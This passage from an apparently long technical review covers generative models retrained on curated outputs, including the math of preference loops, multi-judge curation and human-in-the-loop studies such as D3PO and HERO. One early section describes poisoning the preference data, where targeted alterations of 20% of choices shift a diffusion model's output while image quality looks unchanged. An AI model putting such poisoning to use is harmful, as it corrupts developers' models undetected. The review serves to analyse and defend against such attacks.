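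Malicious users who always pick B can make A disappear. If they make a fraction $\phi$ of the choices, A's growth becomes $(0.5 - 1.5\phi)\,p(1-p)$, which is negative when $\phi$ is more than a third. This threshold is much lower when honest users have only a weak preference for A, falling to about 2% if they prefer A 51% of the time.

For very large pools, the update gives an exact formula for the change in the honest reward:

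$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{next}}}[e^{r}] = \mathbb{E}_{p}[e^{r}] + (1-\phi)\frac{\mathrm{Var}_p[e^{r}]}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r}]} + \phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_p[e^{r},e^{\tilde r}]}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{\tilde r}]}$$

If the malicious users tend to like the same images as everyone else, the covariance is positive and the honest reward rises despite them. If the covariance is negative, whether the honest reward rises depends on which of the last two terms is larger.

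For smaller pools, Wei and Zhang give upper and lower bounds, but the printed bounds fail when the covariance is positive. Suppose half of the choices come from "malicious" users whose taste matches that of the honest users. In the two-type example with pairs, the true gain is $p(1-p)$, which is below the printed lower bound of $1.33\,p(1-p)$. Swapping the divisors of the covariance terms in the two bounds fixes this example.

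The experiments retrained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, with a reward that ranked the ten classes from airplanes (best) to trucks (worst). Wei and Zhang altered 20% of the recorded preferences, either at random or in the way they expected to do the most damage. With unaltered preferences, airplanes made up a growing share of the output. With random alterations, airplanes and cars still did fairly well, though the results varied a lot between runs. With targeted alterations, horses, ships and trucks came to dominate the output. The pictures did not get noticeably worse, so a developer who checked only their quality would have missed the attack.

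After one round, the honest loop had an average reward of 6.36, and the attacked loops had between 5.47 and 5.65. Equal class shares would give 5.5, so a single attacked round mostly cancelled the improvement, and the reversal built up in later rounds. In these experiments, a scorer trained on the comparisons selected the images, which may explain why altering 20% of the preferences was enough, since a distorted scorer can misjudge every image.

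Real images limit the damage just as they limit the gain. With pairs and a curated share of one third, type A settles at 9.0% instead of 12.8% if users who always pick B make half of the choices. Without real images, type A would vanish. On CIFAR-10, adding real images moved the class shares back towards those of the real dataset but not towards users' preferences.

Another possible defence is to filter out unusual choices. However, the formula does not distinguish an attacker from an honest user with unusual taste, and Wei and Zhang warn that such a filter could remove the real preferences of minorities.

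### An owner and a public who choose in turn

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, consider two judges who both act in every round. The owner of the model has the reward $r_O$ and the public has $r_P$. A round has four steps:

1. The owner chooses from pools of images in the dataset.
2. The developer trains the next model on the owner's choices.
3. The public chooses from pools of images that the new model made.
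4. The public's choices join the dataset.

The paper describes three long-run outcomes, which depend on how much the two judges' favourites overlap. A judge's favourites are the images to which it gives its highest reward.

| Favourites | What survives |
|---|---|
| The same for both | The shared favourites, in their original proportions |
| Partly overlapping | Only the images that are favourites of both |
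| No overlap | The owner's favourites, narrowed to those among them that the public likes best |

The first outcome is the same as with a single judge, so agreement does not protect variety. In the second, anything that only one side loves disappears, including specialised or unusual work. In the third, the owner has nearly all the power, because the public can only choose among images the owner already likes best.

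This third result depends on how strongly the public's choices affect the next model, and the equations do not specify this. Formally, the owner chooses from a dataset that includes the public's earlier picks. But the paper assumes that samples from this dataset look like the current model's output, so only the owner's reward remains in the update. With that update alone, the model would keep all of the owner's favourites, and the public would have no influence even where its favourites overlap with the owner's.

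Suppose instead that both selections act at full strength in every round, with very large pools. The owner's selection multiplies the probability of each image by $e^{r_O}$ and the public's by $e^{r_P}$, up to rescaling. After $t$ rounds,

$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,(r_O(x)+r_P(x))}$$

The images with the highest sum of the two rewards now win. If some images are favourites of both judges, they have the highest sum, so the first two outcomes still hold. The third does not. Take a generator that makes three kinds of picture:

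| Kind | Owner's reward | Public's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Sketches | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Paintings | 2 | 2 | 4 |

According to the paper's theorem, only photographs survive. At full strength, however, only paintings survive, although they are nobody's favourite. The ratio of paintings to each of the other two kinds grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, in each round. Paintings also take over, but more slowly, if the public's picks accumulate in a growing dataset from which the owner then chooses.

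More generally, let the public's choices count $c$ times as much as the owner's, so that the exponent is $t\,(r_O + c\,r_P)$. Photographs win if $c$ is below one half, paintings if between one half and 2, and sketches if above 2. For the theorem to hold for all rewards, the public's total influence would have to keep growing but become negligible next to the owner's. The owner's power therefore comes from the weight of its choices. Choosing first gives it no advantage, because multiplying by the two factors in either order gives the same final state.

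The paper also proves that neither side can gain by misstating its taste, but this result fails at full strength too. If the owner triples its stated rewards, the summed reward is 9 for photographs and 8 for paintings, so the owner gets its favourite.

The simulations do not settle whether the loop follows the theorem or favours the highest sum of the two judges' rewards. In one, the images are points in a plane, and each judge likes the points inside a circle of radius 1. Outside the circle, the reward falls with distance. When the circles did not overlap, the points gathered in the part of the owner's circle nearest the public's, as the theorem predicts. But with the rewards the researchers used, the nearest points of the two circles both have the highest possible sum, −1. A loop that favoured the highest sum would keep both, and the owner's selection just before training would then shift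 the model's output towards the owner's side.

In another simulation, the language model GPT-2 generated short texts, and the judges preferred different lengths. In the conflict case, the public wanted 5 or 6 words, and the output settled at around 4. The owner's preference is 1 to 3 words in the experiment's description but 3 or 4 in the results caption. If the description is right, the result was a compromise that contradicts the theorem, whereas the caption's figure would mean that the owner's preference prevailed.

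Falahati and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem. When the owner's and the public's favourites differ, a loop cannot have all three of these properties:

- Full coverage: some images that only the owner ranks highest survive, and so do some that only the public ranks highest.
- Symmetric influence: swapping the two judges' rewards leaves the final state unchanged.
- Independence from the start: every initial model that can produce all the images leads to the same final state.

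They present the theorem as a limit on any repeated curation that uses Bradley-Terry choices, but it can fail when a random draw decides who makes each choice. It holds when judges choose in turn at full strength. In that case, coverage usually fails because only the images with the highest sum survive. If favourites of each side tie for the highest sum, both kinds survive in their starting proportions, so the final state depends on the initial model instead.

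### A randomly drawn judge for each choice

In their other paper, on what they call pluralistic curation, Falahati and colleagues let only one judge make each choice. A random draw selects the first judge with probability $q$ and the second with probability $1-q$, and the judge then picks from a pool of K images. The update is

$$p_{\text{next}}(x) = p(x)\,\big[q\,H_{r_1}(x) + (1-q)\,H_{r_2}(x)\big]$$

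This is the same formula as for malicious users, with $q = 1-\phi$, but now both tastes are legitimate. The number $q$ could be the share of users in one group or a weight that the developer sets.

The two selection factors are added here, whereas they are multiplied when judges choose in turn. When both judges must approve an image in every round, a low reward from either one makes the image less likely to be kept, so the loop favours images that both find acceptable. When one judge's approval is enough, an image can survive on the choices of a single group.

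In the example with three kinds of picture, suppose that pools are very large, each judge makes half of the choices, and the output is half photographs and half sketches, with a trace of paintings. Each judge's average $e^r$ is $(e^3+1)/2$, or about 10.5, and a painting's is $e^2$, or about 7.4. The share of paintings is therefore multiplied by 0.70 every round, so they die out, while photographs and sketches keep their equal shares. If both judges valued paintings at 2.5 instead of 2, the factor would be 1.16, and paintings would take over. Random alternation therefore preserves two groups' favourites only if there is no sufficiently good compromise. The proof rules out such a compromise by assuming that the share of all other images shrinks by at least a fixed proportion every round.

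The long-run split between the groups also depends on how much each judge likes the other's favourites. Let $a$ be the final share of the first judge's favourites. Falahati and colleagues prove for very large pools that, if the share settles strictly between 0 and 1, it lies between these limits:

$$\frac{q-\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_1} \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{q}{1-\kappa_2}$$

where a limit below 0 counts as 0 and one above 1 counts as 1. The leakage factor $\kappa_1$ limits how much weight the first judge gives to the second judge's favourites, relative to its own. $\kappa_2$ does the same for the second judge. If each judge prefers its own type 75% of the time, both factors are one third. If each judge cares only about its own type, they are close to zero and $a$ is close to $q$. A separate result guarantees that both groups survive whenever $q$ lies between $\kappa_1$ and $1-\kappa_2$.

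The limits are loose for moderate preferences. With $q$ at 60% and both leakage factors at one third, they allow any share from 40% to 90%. With just two types, the exact share is $2q - 0.5$, or 70%. The larger group ends up with more than its share of the choices because its members sometimes win the other judge's vote too.

Small pools make this much worse. The table shows the final share of type A when its supporters and opponents each choose the type they prefer 75% of the time.

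| Choices made by A's supporters | Pairs | Pools of four | Very large pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stays at its starting share | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 100% | 69% | 60% |
| 60% | 100% | 90% | 70% |
| 70% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

With pairs, the two groups' choices average out to one preference, and the type with more support takes over, however small its lead. In larger pools, a rare type often faces several rivals of the other type, so its supporters can multiply its share by more each time they choose. But the cap on $H$ limits this advantage. If only one group picks a type, and that group makes a fraction $q$ of the choices, the type's share is multiplied by at most $qK$ each round, so the type vanishes if $q$ is less than $1/K$. For example, a group that makes a fifth of the choices can't keep its favourites from vanishing in a loop with pools of four unless other people sometimes pick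 them too.

Falahati and colleagues tested pool sizes from 16 to 1,024 and found that results above 256 were almost the same as for unlimited pools. People seldom compare even 16 images at once, so the theory of unlimited pools is a poor guide to loops with human judges.

### What counts as a fair split

Falahati and colleagues interpret the final state as a weighted Nash bargain, a standard solution to the problem of dividing gains between two parties. Each judge's gain is its average reward minus what it would get if the other judge's favourites made up the whole output. The Nash solution maximizes the first judge's gain raised to the power $q$ times the second's raised to the power $1-q$. If the first judge's favourites make up a share $a$ of the output, this product is proportional to $a^q(1-a)^{1-q}$, which is highest at $a = q$.

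The bargain doesn't depend on the sizes of the rewards, so it divides the output according to how often each judge chooses rather than how much each cares. It is also limited to mixtures of the two groups' favourites, which rules out a compromise like the paintings.

A related quantity covers compromises too. With very large pools, random alternation never lowers

$$q\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r_1}] + (1-q)\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r_2}]$$

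and each round raises it by at least the KL divergence of the new model from the old one. The logarithms make it costly to leave either judge with almost nothing. Judges who choose in turn at full strength push the model towards the highest average of $r_O + r_P$ instead, where one judge's large gain can outweigh the other's loss.

Random alternation also shows that the impossibility theorem does not cover every loop. With two types, two judges with opposite preferences, very large pools and $q$ at one half, both types end at 50% from any starting mixture that contains both, and swapping the judges changes nothing. This loop has full coverage, symmetric influence and independence from the start, so a developer doesn't always have to give up one of the three. Pools of four give the same result, but with pools of two, each type keeps its starting share. If $q$ is not one half, swapping the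 judges changes the outcome.

### Experiments with several rewards

Random alternation worked as predicted on artificial data. Falahati and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to points in a plane, using two rewards centred on different places and pools of 100. The output kept two clusters, and their sizes closely followed $q$. When the researchers moved the centres to within about 2 of each other, the clusters merged into a compromise. The test somewhat favoured the theory, because the researchers gave the model exactly two clusters to fit from the tenth round on.

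The results on CIFAR-10 were less tidy. The generator was a flow matching model retrained for 25 rounds, and each judge preferred a different class. Entropy measures how evenly the output covers the classes. It is zero if all the images belong to one class and about 2.30 if all ten classes are equally common. The last column gives the entropy the output would have if it contained only the judges' favourite classes, each in proportion to how often its judge chose.

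| Judges and their shares of the choices | FID | Entropy | Entropy for a proportional split |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100.0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Two, 10% and 90% | 90.1 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Two, 30% and 70% | 83.2 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| Two, 40% and 60% | 80.2 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Two, 50% each | 77.6 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| Three, equal | 64.2 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| Five, equal | 35.9 | 1.69 | 1.61 |

With equal shares, the output stayed more varied than a proportional split would be, because some of the other classes had not yet disappeared. But when one judge made only 30% of the choices, its favourite class nearly vanished, whereas the theory of unlimited pools predicts that a minority of that size with strong preferences would keep about 30% of the output. Small pools, imperfect training and finite batches could all have contributed to the difference. The experiment supports balanced alternation as a way to preserve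 variety, but it provides little evidence that a minority would keep its proportional share. The improvement in FID is weak evidence about the quality of individual pictures, because FID also improves when the output covers more classes.

Falahati and colleagues repeated the test with PickScore, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor as scorers. Loops with one scorer ended with an FID of about 60 to 72, loops with two at 52 to 58, and the loop with all three at about 44. The variance of a scorer's ratings mostly survived only if that scorer was used in the loop. With PickScore and ImageReward in the loop, the variance of the aesthetic ratings collapsed almost as far as with a single scorer. All three scorers were trained on full-size images, and PickScore and ImageReward are also designed to take a prompt, so their ratings of tiny CIFAR-10 images may not mean much to people.

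A language experiment gave similar results. The researchers retrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, for 30 rounds on texts selected for helpfulness, for safety, or for one of the two, chosen at random with equal probability. Selecting for one quality alone made the other worse, whereas choosing between them at random kept both competitive and preserved more varied wording.

The paper's numerical checks of the theory warrant some caution. According to the text, images outside the two favoured groups disappear about ten times faster when the groups are far apart than when they are close together, but the accompanying table gives nearly the same speed at every distance.

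### Models that train on each other's images

Conflicting choices can also reach a model through another model's outputs. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that retrain in rounds. Each one trains on a mixture of real data, its own outputs and the other model's outputs. A judge chooses some of the generated data, and the two models can have different judges. If both use enough real data, the pair settles into a unique stable state.

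The paper asks how this stable state changes when one model gets slightly more curated data. Let $a$ be the direction in which the curated data push that model's weights, and let $g$ be the direction that most improves its alignment, meaning its average reward on a fixed set of test inputs. In isolation, more curation would help if the inner product $\langle g, a\rangle$ were positive. With two models, the long-run effect has the sign of

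$$\langle g,\, S\,a\rangle$$

The matrix $S$ accounts for everything that happens afterwards, as the first model's change alters the second model, whose new outputs alter the first, and so on. $S$ can change the direction of the push, so curation that helps immediately can do harm in the long run.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that writes captions and another that makes images. Two numbers, $\theta$, describe the first model, and two more, $\phi$, describe the second. In every round, they follow the rules

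$$\theta = W_1\phi + \lambda a, \qquad \phi = W_2\theta$$

where $\lambda$ is the amount of curation. The example in the paper does produce a reversal, but the product of its two matrices has an eigenvalue of about −1.64. Each round would therefore enlarge part of the error and flip its sign, and the models would never reach the stable state that the example describes.

Other numbers give a reversal in a loop that does settle. Let $W_1$ be the identity matrix, and let

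$$W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0.18 & 0.36\\ 0.36 & 0.72\end{pmatrix}, \qquad a = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Alignment is the first coordinate of $\theta$. The eigenvalues of $W_2$ are 0.9 and 0, so any disturbance fades. One extra unit of curation directly raises the first coordinate by 1 and lowers the second by 1. The image model then mixes the two coordinates, and the fall in the second starts to drag down the first. In the next round, the image model passes back $W_2 a = (-0.18, -0.36)$, and each later round passes back 90% of the previous amount. The long-run change is

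$$(I - W_1W_2)^{-1}a = \begin{pmatrix}-0.8\\-4.6\end{pmatrix}$$

| Rounds with the extra curation | Change in alignment |
|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 |
| 2 | +0.82 |
| 5 | +0.38 |
| 8 | +0.06 |
| 9 | −0.03 |
| 20 | −0.56 |
| In the long run | −0.80 |

A developer who stopped measuring after eight rounds would conclude that the extra curation had helped.

The paper gives a condition on the angle between $a$ and $g$ that rules out such reversals. In this example, the angle would have to be less than about 6 degrees, but it is 45. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the models converge if the coupling between them is weak enough. In linear examples like this one, that convergence condition limits the feedback so much that a reversal is possible only if the angle is above about 86 degrees, where curation has almost no direct benefit. The example above converges even though it doesn't meet this condition.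 Large reversals of this kind therefore require coupling too strong for the paper's convergence guarantee to apply.

A larger simulation, with 24 numbers per model, also settled. At both coupling strengths that the researchers examined closely, more curation improved the alignment of the model that received it. At the stronger coupling, more curation also worsened the other model's alignment.

### Warm and cool images

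Zhang and colleagues also trained two diffusion models on CIFAR-10, one with a judge that preferred warm colours (reds, oranges and yellows) and the other with a judge that preferred cool ones (cyans and blues). Each model started from 25,000 real images and then trained on 8,000 images per round, half real and half curated. To test the effect of more curation, they added 2,000 curated images per round for the warm model, raising its curated share from 50% to 60%. They compared six settings that differed in how many of each model's generated images came from the other model.

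When the warm model took at most 30% of its generated images from the cool one, the extra curation increased its reward, but in one setting with a larger share, the curation lowered it. When the models took 70% and 80% of their generated images from each other, neither developed a strong tone, and the extra curation made little difference. The colours swung back and forth at first, then settled close to those of real photographs.

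When all of the cool model's curated images came from the warm model, the cool model's pictures gradually turned warm. This could happen even if its developer wanted cool images throughout.

The reversal in the warm model probably has a simpler cause than the feedback in the matrix example. Many of the added images came from a model with the opposite taste, so the extra data may have pushed in the wrong direction from the start, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. The test shows that a larger curated share doesn't always help, but it gives little evidence that feedback alone can make helpful data harmful. The rewards were also extreme. The easiest way to score highly was to make a picture almost entirely one colour, and many later images became blurred patches with the original class unrecognisable.

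A last experiment shows how an evaluation can miss the influence of another model. One copy of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B summarised long articles, and another paraphrased short texts. Each then trained only on data from the other. Their scores on their own tasks hardly changed, but their behaviour on the other task's texts did. The summariser learned to shorten the short texts. Similarly, an image generator could pick up another model's style for flowers while its developer tests it only on portraits.

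## Experiments with people judging every round

Researchers have run only a few experiments in which they retrained a diffusion model, round after round, on people's choices among its latest images. People judge images slowly, so most of these studies involve a handful of raters, a few prompts and ten rounds or fewer. But people can judge qualities that have no good automatic scorer, such as whether a hand looks anatomically normal.

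### Training on one denoising step at a time

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) adapted DPO to this setting in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*. A retraining loop can save the whole denoising path behind each new image, so in principle it could apply DPO to the probabilities of complete paths. The straightforward way to compute that update keeps the network's intermediate results for every step in memory. Yang and colleagues estimated that this takes about 6 gigabytes per step even with LoRA, or 120 gigabytes for 20 steps, while each of their four graphics processors had 32 gigabytes.

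Wallace and colleagues avoid the problem by adding fresh noise to the finished image instead of using the path. Yang and colleagues keep the path but treat each step as a separate comparison. Their method, D3PO, uses this loss for the step from noise level $t$ to $t-1$:

$$\mathcal{L}_t(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t)}\right)\right]$$

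As before, $w$ marks the winner and $l$ the loser. Reducing the loss raises the probability of the winner's step relative to the loser's, compared with the same ratio under the reference model. The program needs memory for only one step at a time. With 20 denoising steps, each human choice supplies 20 training terms.

A program could use whole paths despite limited memory by first adding up the log-ratios along both paths without storing the intermediate results, then computing the gradient step by step. This would take extra passes through the network.

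People see only the finished images, so D3PO assumes that every denoising step behind the preferred image was better than the matching step behind the other. Yang and colleagues take this idea from game-playing programs that learn by crediting every move in a game they won. This method credits many steps wrongly, but the errors partly cancel out over many pairs.

D3PO follows DPO's theory less closely than the formula implies. In ordinary DPO, the unknown constant $Z$ cancels because both images come from the same prompt. For a single denoising step, $Z$ also depends on the current noisy image. The two paths start from the same noise, so $Z$ cancels at the first step, but not at later steps, where the noisy images differ. The derivation by Yang and colleagues leaves $Z$ out, so the main evidence for D3PO is its results.

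In the experiments with human judges, the model from each round became the reference model for the next. The penalty $\beta$ therefore limited how far the model moved within each round, but no term in the loss kept the final model close to the original.

### Hands, bodies, safety and prompts

Yang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 for most of their experiments. The table lists three of the four tasks that relied on human judges.

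| Task | Prompts | Images per round | Rounds | People judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal hands | "1 hand" | 1,000 | 5 | Number not given |
| Safe images | 14 suggestive phrases, such as "provocative art" | 1,000 | 10 | 2 |
| Match to the prompt | 4,000 per round | 8,000, in pairs | 10 | 16 |

In the hand experiment, the model made seven images at a time from the same starting noise, and a person marked those with deformed hands. Every unmarked image counted as better than every marked one. Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024) later used the same task in *Human-Feedback Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Online Diffusion Model Finetuning*. They found that 11.9% of the untuned model's hands were normal and cite 33.3% for D3PO after about 5,000 marked images.

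This is a clear improvement, but much slower than the idealized theory predicts. If a judge always picked the normal hand from a mixed pair, and the model copied the winners perfectly, the share of normal hands would rise from 11.9% to 98% in five rounds. One likely reason is that many groups of seven had no normal hand for the judge to pick. If 11.9% of hands are normal and the images are independent, 41% of groups have none. Images that start from the same noise tend to resemble one another, so the real figure was probably higher.

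After tuning, most of the hands had open fingers. Yang and colleagues present this as an improvement, and the pictures do show five fingers more often. But a model that could no longer draw fists and pointing fingers would produce the same result, and they did not measure variety.

The fourth task used Anything v5, which generates anime characters, and prompts that a tagging program derived from 442 game illustrations. The share of deformed bodies fell quickly at first and then levelled off. In the safety task, one person marked the images and another checked the marks. By the end, the model consistently produced safe images for the suggestive phrases.

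The largest test concerned how well images match their prompts. The 16 judges compared 40,000 pairs over ten rounds. Five other people then judged images from four models on 300 prompts.

| Model | ImageReward score | Share of raters' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.04 | 14.7% |
| Trained on the preferred images only | 0.08 | 11.0% |
| Trained with reward weights, as in Lee and colleagues | 0.17 | 18.7% |
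| D3PO | 0.27 | 55.7% |

This is the strongest evidence that fresh human choices can improve a generator across many prompts. It is also relevant to the theory of curated loops, which assumes that the model trains only on the winners. Here, training only on the winners brought no improvement that people noticed, even though the images presumably came from the model itself. Yang and colleagues don't say whether the model trained this way also received new images in every round, so the comparison may understate what such training can do in a loop.

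In a separate test, the researchers replaced the human judges with file size and the LAION aesthetic predictor. D3PO used only which image in each pair scored higher, yet it nearly matched methods that trained on the scores themselves. So training on people's comparisons may work almost as well as training on their scores, and people find comparisons easier to give.

### One round of HERO

Collecting 5,000 judgments for a single prompt is a lot of work. At five seconds each, they take about seven hours. Hiranaka and colleagues designed a method called HERO to get by with fewer. It works on one prompt at a time, and a round has six steps:

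1. The model makes a batch of 64 or 128 images. The program saves each image's starting noise and its latent, the compressed version of the image that Stable Diffusion works with internally.
2. A person marks each image as good or bad and picks the best of the good ones.
3. A small network learns from these marks to place good images close to the best one and bad images further away.
4. Each image's similarity to the best image becomes its reward.
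5. The program updates the generator with DDPO, using these rewards.
6. The next batch starts from noise close to that of the best and good images.

The small network turns each latent into a list of 4,096 numbers. The program compares two such lists by their cosine similarity $S$, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For the best image, a good image and a bad one, the training loss is

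$$\max\{\,S(\text{best},\text{bad}) - S(\text{best},\text{good}) + 0.5,\ 0\,\}$$

The loss is zero once the good image is more similar to the best one by at least 0.5. The published formula swaps the two similarities, which would push the good images away from the best one. During training, the program applies a few extra layers before it compares the images, and it removes those layers when it calculates rewards.

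The similarity measure gives DDPO more information than the marks alone, because a good image that closely resembles the best one gets a higher reward than one that barely passed. In one single-prompt test, HERO reached a success rate of 91%, while a version that gave every good image a reward of 1 and every bad image 0 reached 78%. The untuned model's rate was 40%, so the good-or-bad marks produced most of the improvement.

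HERO also shortens the update by training on only the last few denoising steps. On the hand task, this cut training time per round from about ten minutes to two and a half.

### Success with about 500 judgments

On the hand task, HERO produced normal hands 34.2% of the time after 1,152 judgments over nine rounds. D3PO had reached 33.3% with about 5,000 judgments, hence the claim that HERO needs only a quarter as much feedback. The comparison is approximate because the D3PO figure comes from the earlier study, in which different people decided what counted as a normal hand. DreamBooth, a method that teaches a generator a subject from a few pictures, reached 28% after training on four images that people had picked from the first batch.

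The other four tasks used 512 judgments each, in eight rounds of 64 images. The prompts asked for one blue rose in a vase, a black cat sitting inside a cardboard box, a narcissus by a spring with its reflection, and mountains seen from a train window. The table shows the percentage of images that met all the conditions for success.

| Task | Untuned | Longer prompt written by GPT-4 | DreamBooth | DDPO with PickScore | HERO |
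|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue rose | 35.4 | 47.9 | 47.9 | 71.0 | 80.7 |
| Black cat | 42.2 | 36.5 | 45.3 | 55.5 | 75.0 |
| Narcissus | 40.6 | 27.6 | 85.4 | 61.5 | 91.2 |
| Mountains | 41.2 | 93.8 | 92.2 | 37.5 | 99.5 |

HERO has the highest figure in every row, but its lead matters more in some rows than in others. For the mountains, a longer prompt did almost as well without any training. For the narcissus, DreamBooth's success depended heavily on the wording of its prompts, and in a separate test, five of eight wordings had success rates of 92% to 96%. The results for the rose and the cat are more convincing because no alternative came as close.

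The comparison with PickScore shows why fresh human judgments can be useful even when a scorer already exists. Training against PickScore for 50 rounds helped with three tasks but slightly reduced the success rate on the mountain task. Hiranaka and colleagues suggest that people usually prefer a landscape without a window frame in the way, so a score based on general preferences conflicted with the request.

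In the main tests, three people each judged one training run per task, then graded the results of every method for that run. The same person therefore spent eight rounds teaching a model to meet a personal standard and then decided whether it had succeeded. For the black cat task, the success rates of the three runs had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. Sampling 64 images per run would alone produce a deviation of only about 5 points, so the outcome seems to depend on the rater, on chance during training, or on both.

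### Reusing the noise of the chosen images

HERO draws its new starting noises near the saved ones. By default, half of the next batch starts near the best image's noise, and the other half near the noises of the good images. The new noises are spread around each saved noise with a variance of 0.1, compared with 1 for ordinary starting noise. Two new noises drawn around the same saved one therefore have a correlation of about 0.91, and they tend to produce images with similar layouts.

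Hiranaka and colleagues warn that drawing more of the batch from the best image can speed up convergence but may reduce variety or final accuracy. If the whole batch starts near one noise sample, the person can only choose among variations on a single picture. If that picture has a flaw, the rest of the batch probably has it too.

The researchers tested three settings on the black cat task. Starting every image near the best one gave an average success rate of 70.8%, but results varied widely early in training. Treating the best image like any other good one gave a similar average but made training less likely to settle on a poor solution. The half-and-half setting had the highest success rate. The researchers did not measure variety in this test, so they based their warning about it on how the method works.

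The reuse of noise also makes the main results harder to interpret. The researchers generated the test images from the saved noises too, so the success rates depend on both the new weights and the selected noises. Someone who downloaded only the weights and started from ordinary random noise might get a lower success rate and more varied pictures.

The models also learned preferences that weren't in the prompt. In the mountain task, one person preferred green scenery and another preferred snowy scenery. When the researchers gave these two people's models a new prompt about a hiker on a hill, the first drew green mountains and the second drew snowy ones. This is useful in a personal generator, but in a model that serves many people, it would be an unwanted drift towards one judge's taste.

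Desired changes can also carry over to prompts that weren't used in training. Hiranaka and colleagues trained a model to produce less nudity for the single prompt "sexy" and then tested it on the 14 suggestive phrases from the D3PO study. The share of safe images rose from 57.5% to 87.0%, with the images again generated from the saved noises.

With HERO, the model more often produces good images that it could already make. If the first batch contains no good images, the judge has nothing to pick. The theory of curated loops has the same limitation.

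### A hundred rounds on a full wine glass

Image generators have difficulty drawing a completely full wine glass, because people rarely photograph one. In *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses*, Pyatko (2025) used D3PO to train Stable Diffusion on this single task over 100 rounds, far more than in the other human experiments. Pyatko works for Rapidata, which sells human labelling and so had a commercial interest in the outcome. The test compared Rapidata's labellers with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as judges.

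The model made 128 pairs of images per round, or 12,800 in all. People gave two answers for each pair, at a total cost of about $100. GPT-4o cost about $130. Both judges received seven worked examples and the same ranked list of criteria:

1. The picture shows exactly one glass.
2. It shows the glass from the side.
3. The glass has a proper stem, and its bowl is completely visible.
4. The glass is full.
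5. The liquid is wine.

Both models improved. In later comparisons, people preferred the model trained on human choices throughout, and its score rose to between 60% and 70% after round 80. GPT-4o had often failed to detect when the edge of the picture cut off the bowl, and the model trained on its choices increasingly drew glasses with cut-off bowls. A small error in a judge can therefore grow over many rounds into a visible fault in the model.

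The result is weak evidence on whether people are still better judges than AI models. Pyatko reports that o3 and o4-mini-high, two other OpenAI models, correctly answered the question about the bowl that GPT-4o got wrong, and models have improved a lot since then. The test also covered only one prompt. Human raters made the final comparisons, and they may share tastes with the people whose choices trained the winning model.

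When Pyatko removed the criteria and asked only which image matched the prompt better, the model collapsed with either judge, including the human. In theory, random choices only slow a loop down, but a real network also learns from the accidental differences between winners and losers. Because D3PO's reference changes every round, these small errors can accumulate. This is a plausible explanation for the collapse, but Pyatko didn't test it.

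### Medical images

Doctors can spot errors in synthetic medical images that a general scorer would probably miss. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review, describes a medical image generator called MINIM that clinicians rated in three rounds. A scorer trained on their ratings then guided the generator's training. The share of images that received the top mark rose from 70.75% in the first round to 89.25% in the third. Rating images individually can't show whether the generator still covers the unusual cases that doctors also need to see.

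*PrefPaint* (Bui, Phung and colleagues, 2025) applies D3PO to pictures of polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The generator paints a polyp into a selected area of an image, and medical experts mark the results as liked or disliked. An update takes up to 20 minutes on a single consumer graphics processor. Bui and colleagues report that their tuned model did better than existing methods in user studies.

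Their software shows the models as a tree, with the original at the top and a new branch for each update. An expert can select any earlier version to use or train further. If a few rounds of feedback make the model worse, the expert can go back instead of correcting it with more feedback.

Some projects use expert knowledge without asking an expert to judge every image. In *Doctor Approved* (2025), a dermatologist wrote checklists for skin diseases, covering features such as colour and texture, and GPT-4o applied them to the synthetic images.

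In *An Iterative, Pathologist-in-the-Loop Workflow*, Xu, Nasir and colleagues (2026) used StyleGAN2, an older type of generator, to produce images of pancreatic tumours. The pathologists' feedback helped decide which real images to train on, so the model wasn't retrained on chosen outputs. The study is still relevant because it measured variety as well as quality. At the final stage, the researchers moved each image's internal code halfway towards the average for its tumour type. Pathologists rated these images higher and precision rose, but recall and coverage, two measures of variety, fell.

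The evaluation was also more independent than in the HERO study. One of the two pathologists had not helped develop the model, and didn't know which images were real or how the researchers had made the synthetic ones. When Xu and colleagues reduced the four-point ratings to two levels, the pathologists agreed on 80.7% of the images. They disagreed on the rest, so a loop with a single expert may learn that expert's personal standards.

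### Untested losses

The D3PO, HERO and wine-glass studies measured whether the images improved in the way the judges wanted, but not how much the images for a single prompt varied, so a model that drew the same perfect hand every time would have scored 100% on the hand test.

They also tested very little outside the task. An update changes weights that the generator uses for every prompt, so training on "1 hand" could affect portraits, gloves or statues. Hiranaka and colleagues tested whether what the model had learned carried over to related prompts, but not whether it had become worse at unrelated ones. The D3PO test of prompt matching covered a much wider range, but raters judged only how well the images matched the prompts, not what had disappeared from them.

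Short runs are likely to miss a gradual loss of variety like the one in the theory's two-type example. Most of the human experiments stopped after five to ten rounds, and their models learned more slowly than the theory assumes. The final models may therefore still have been at an early stage of narrowing.

None of these studies included a loop with randomly chosen winners either. Such a control would show how much of the change came from the judges and how much from repeated training on the model's own images. Pyatko's runs without criteria come closest, but the judges still had some idea of what they preferred.

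### Diminishing returns in floor plans

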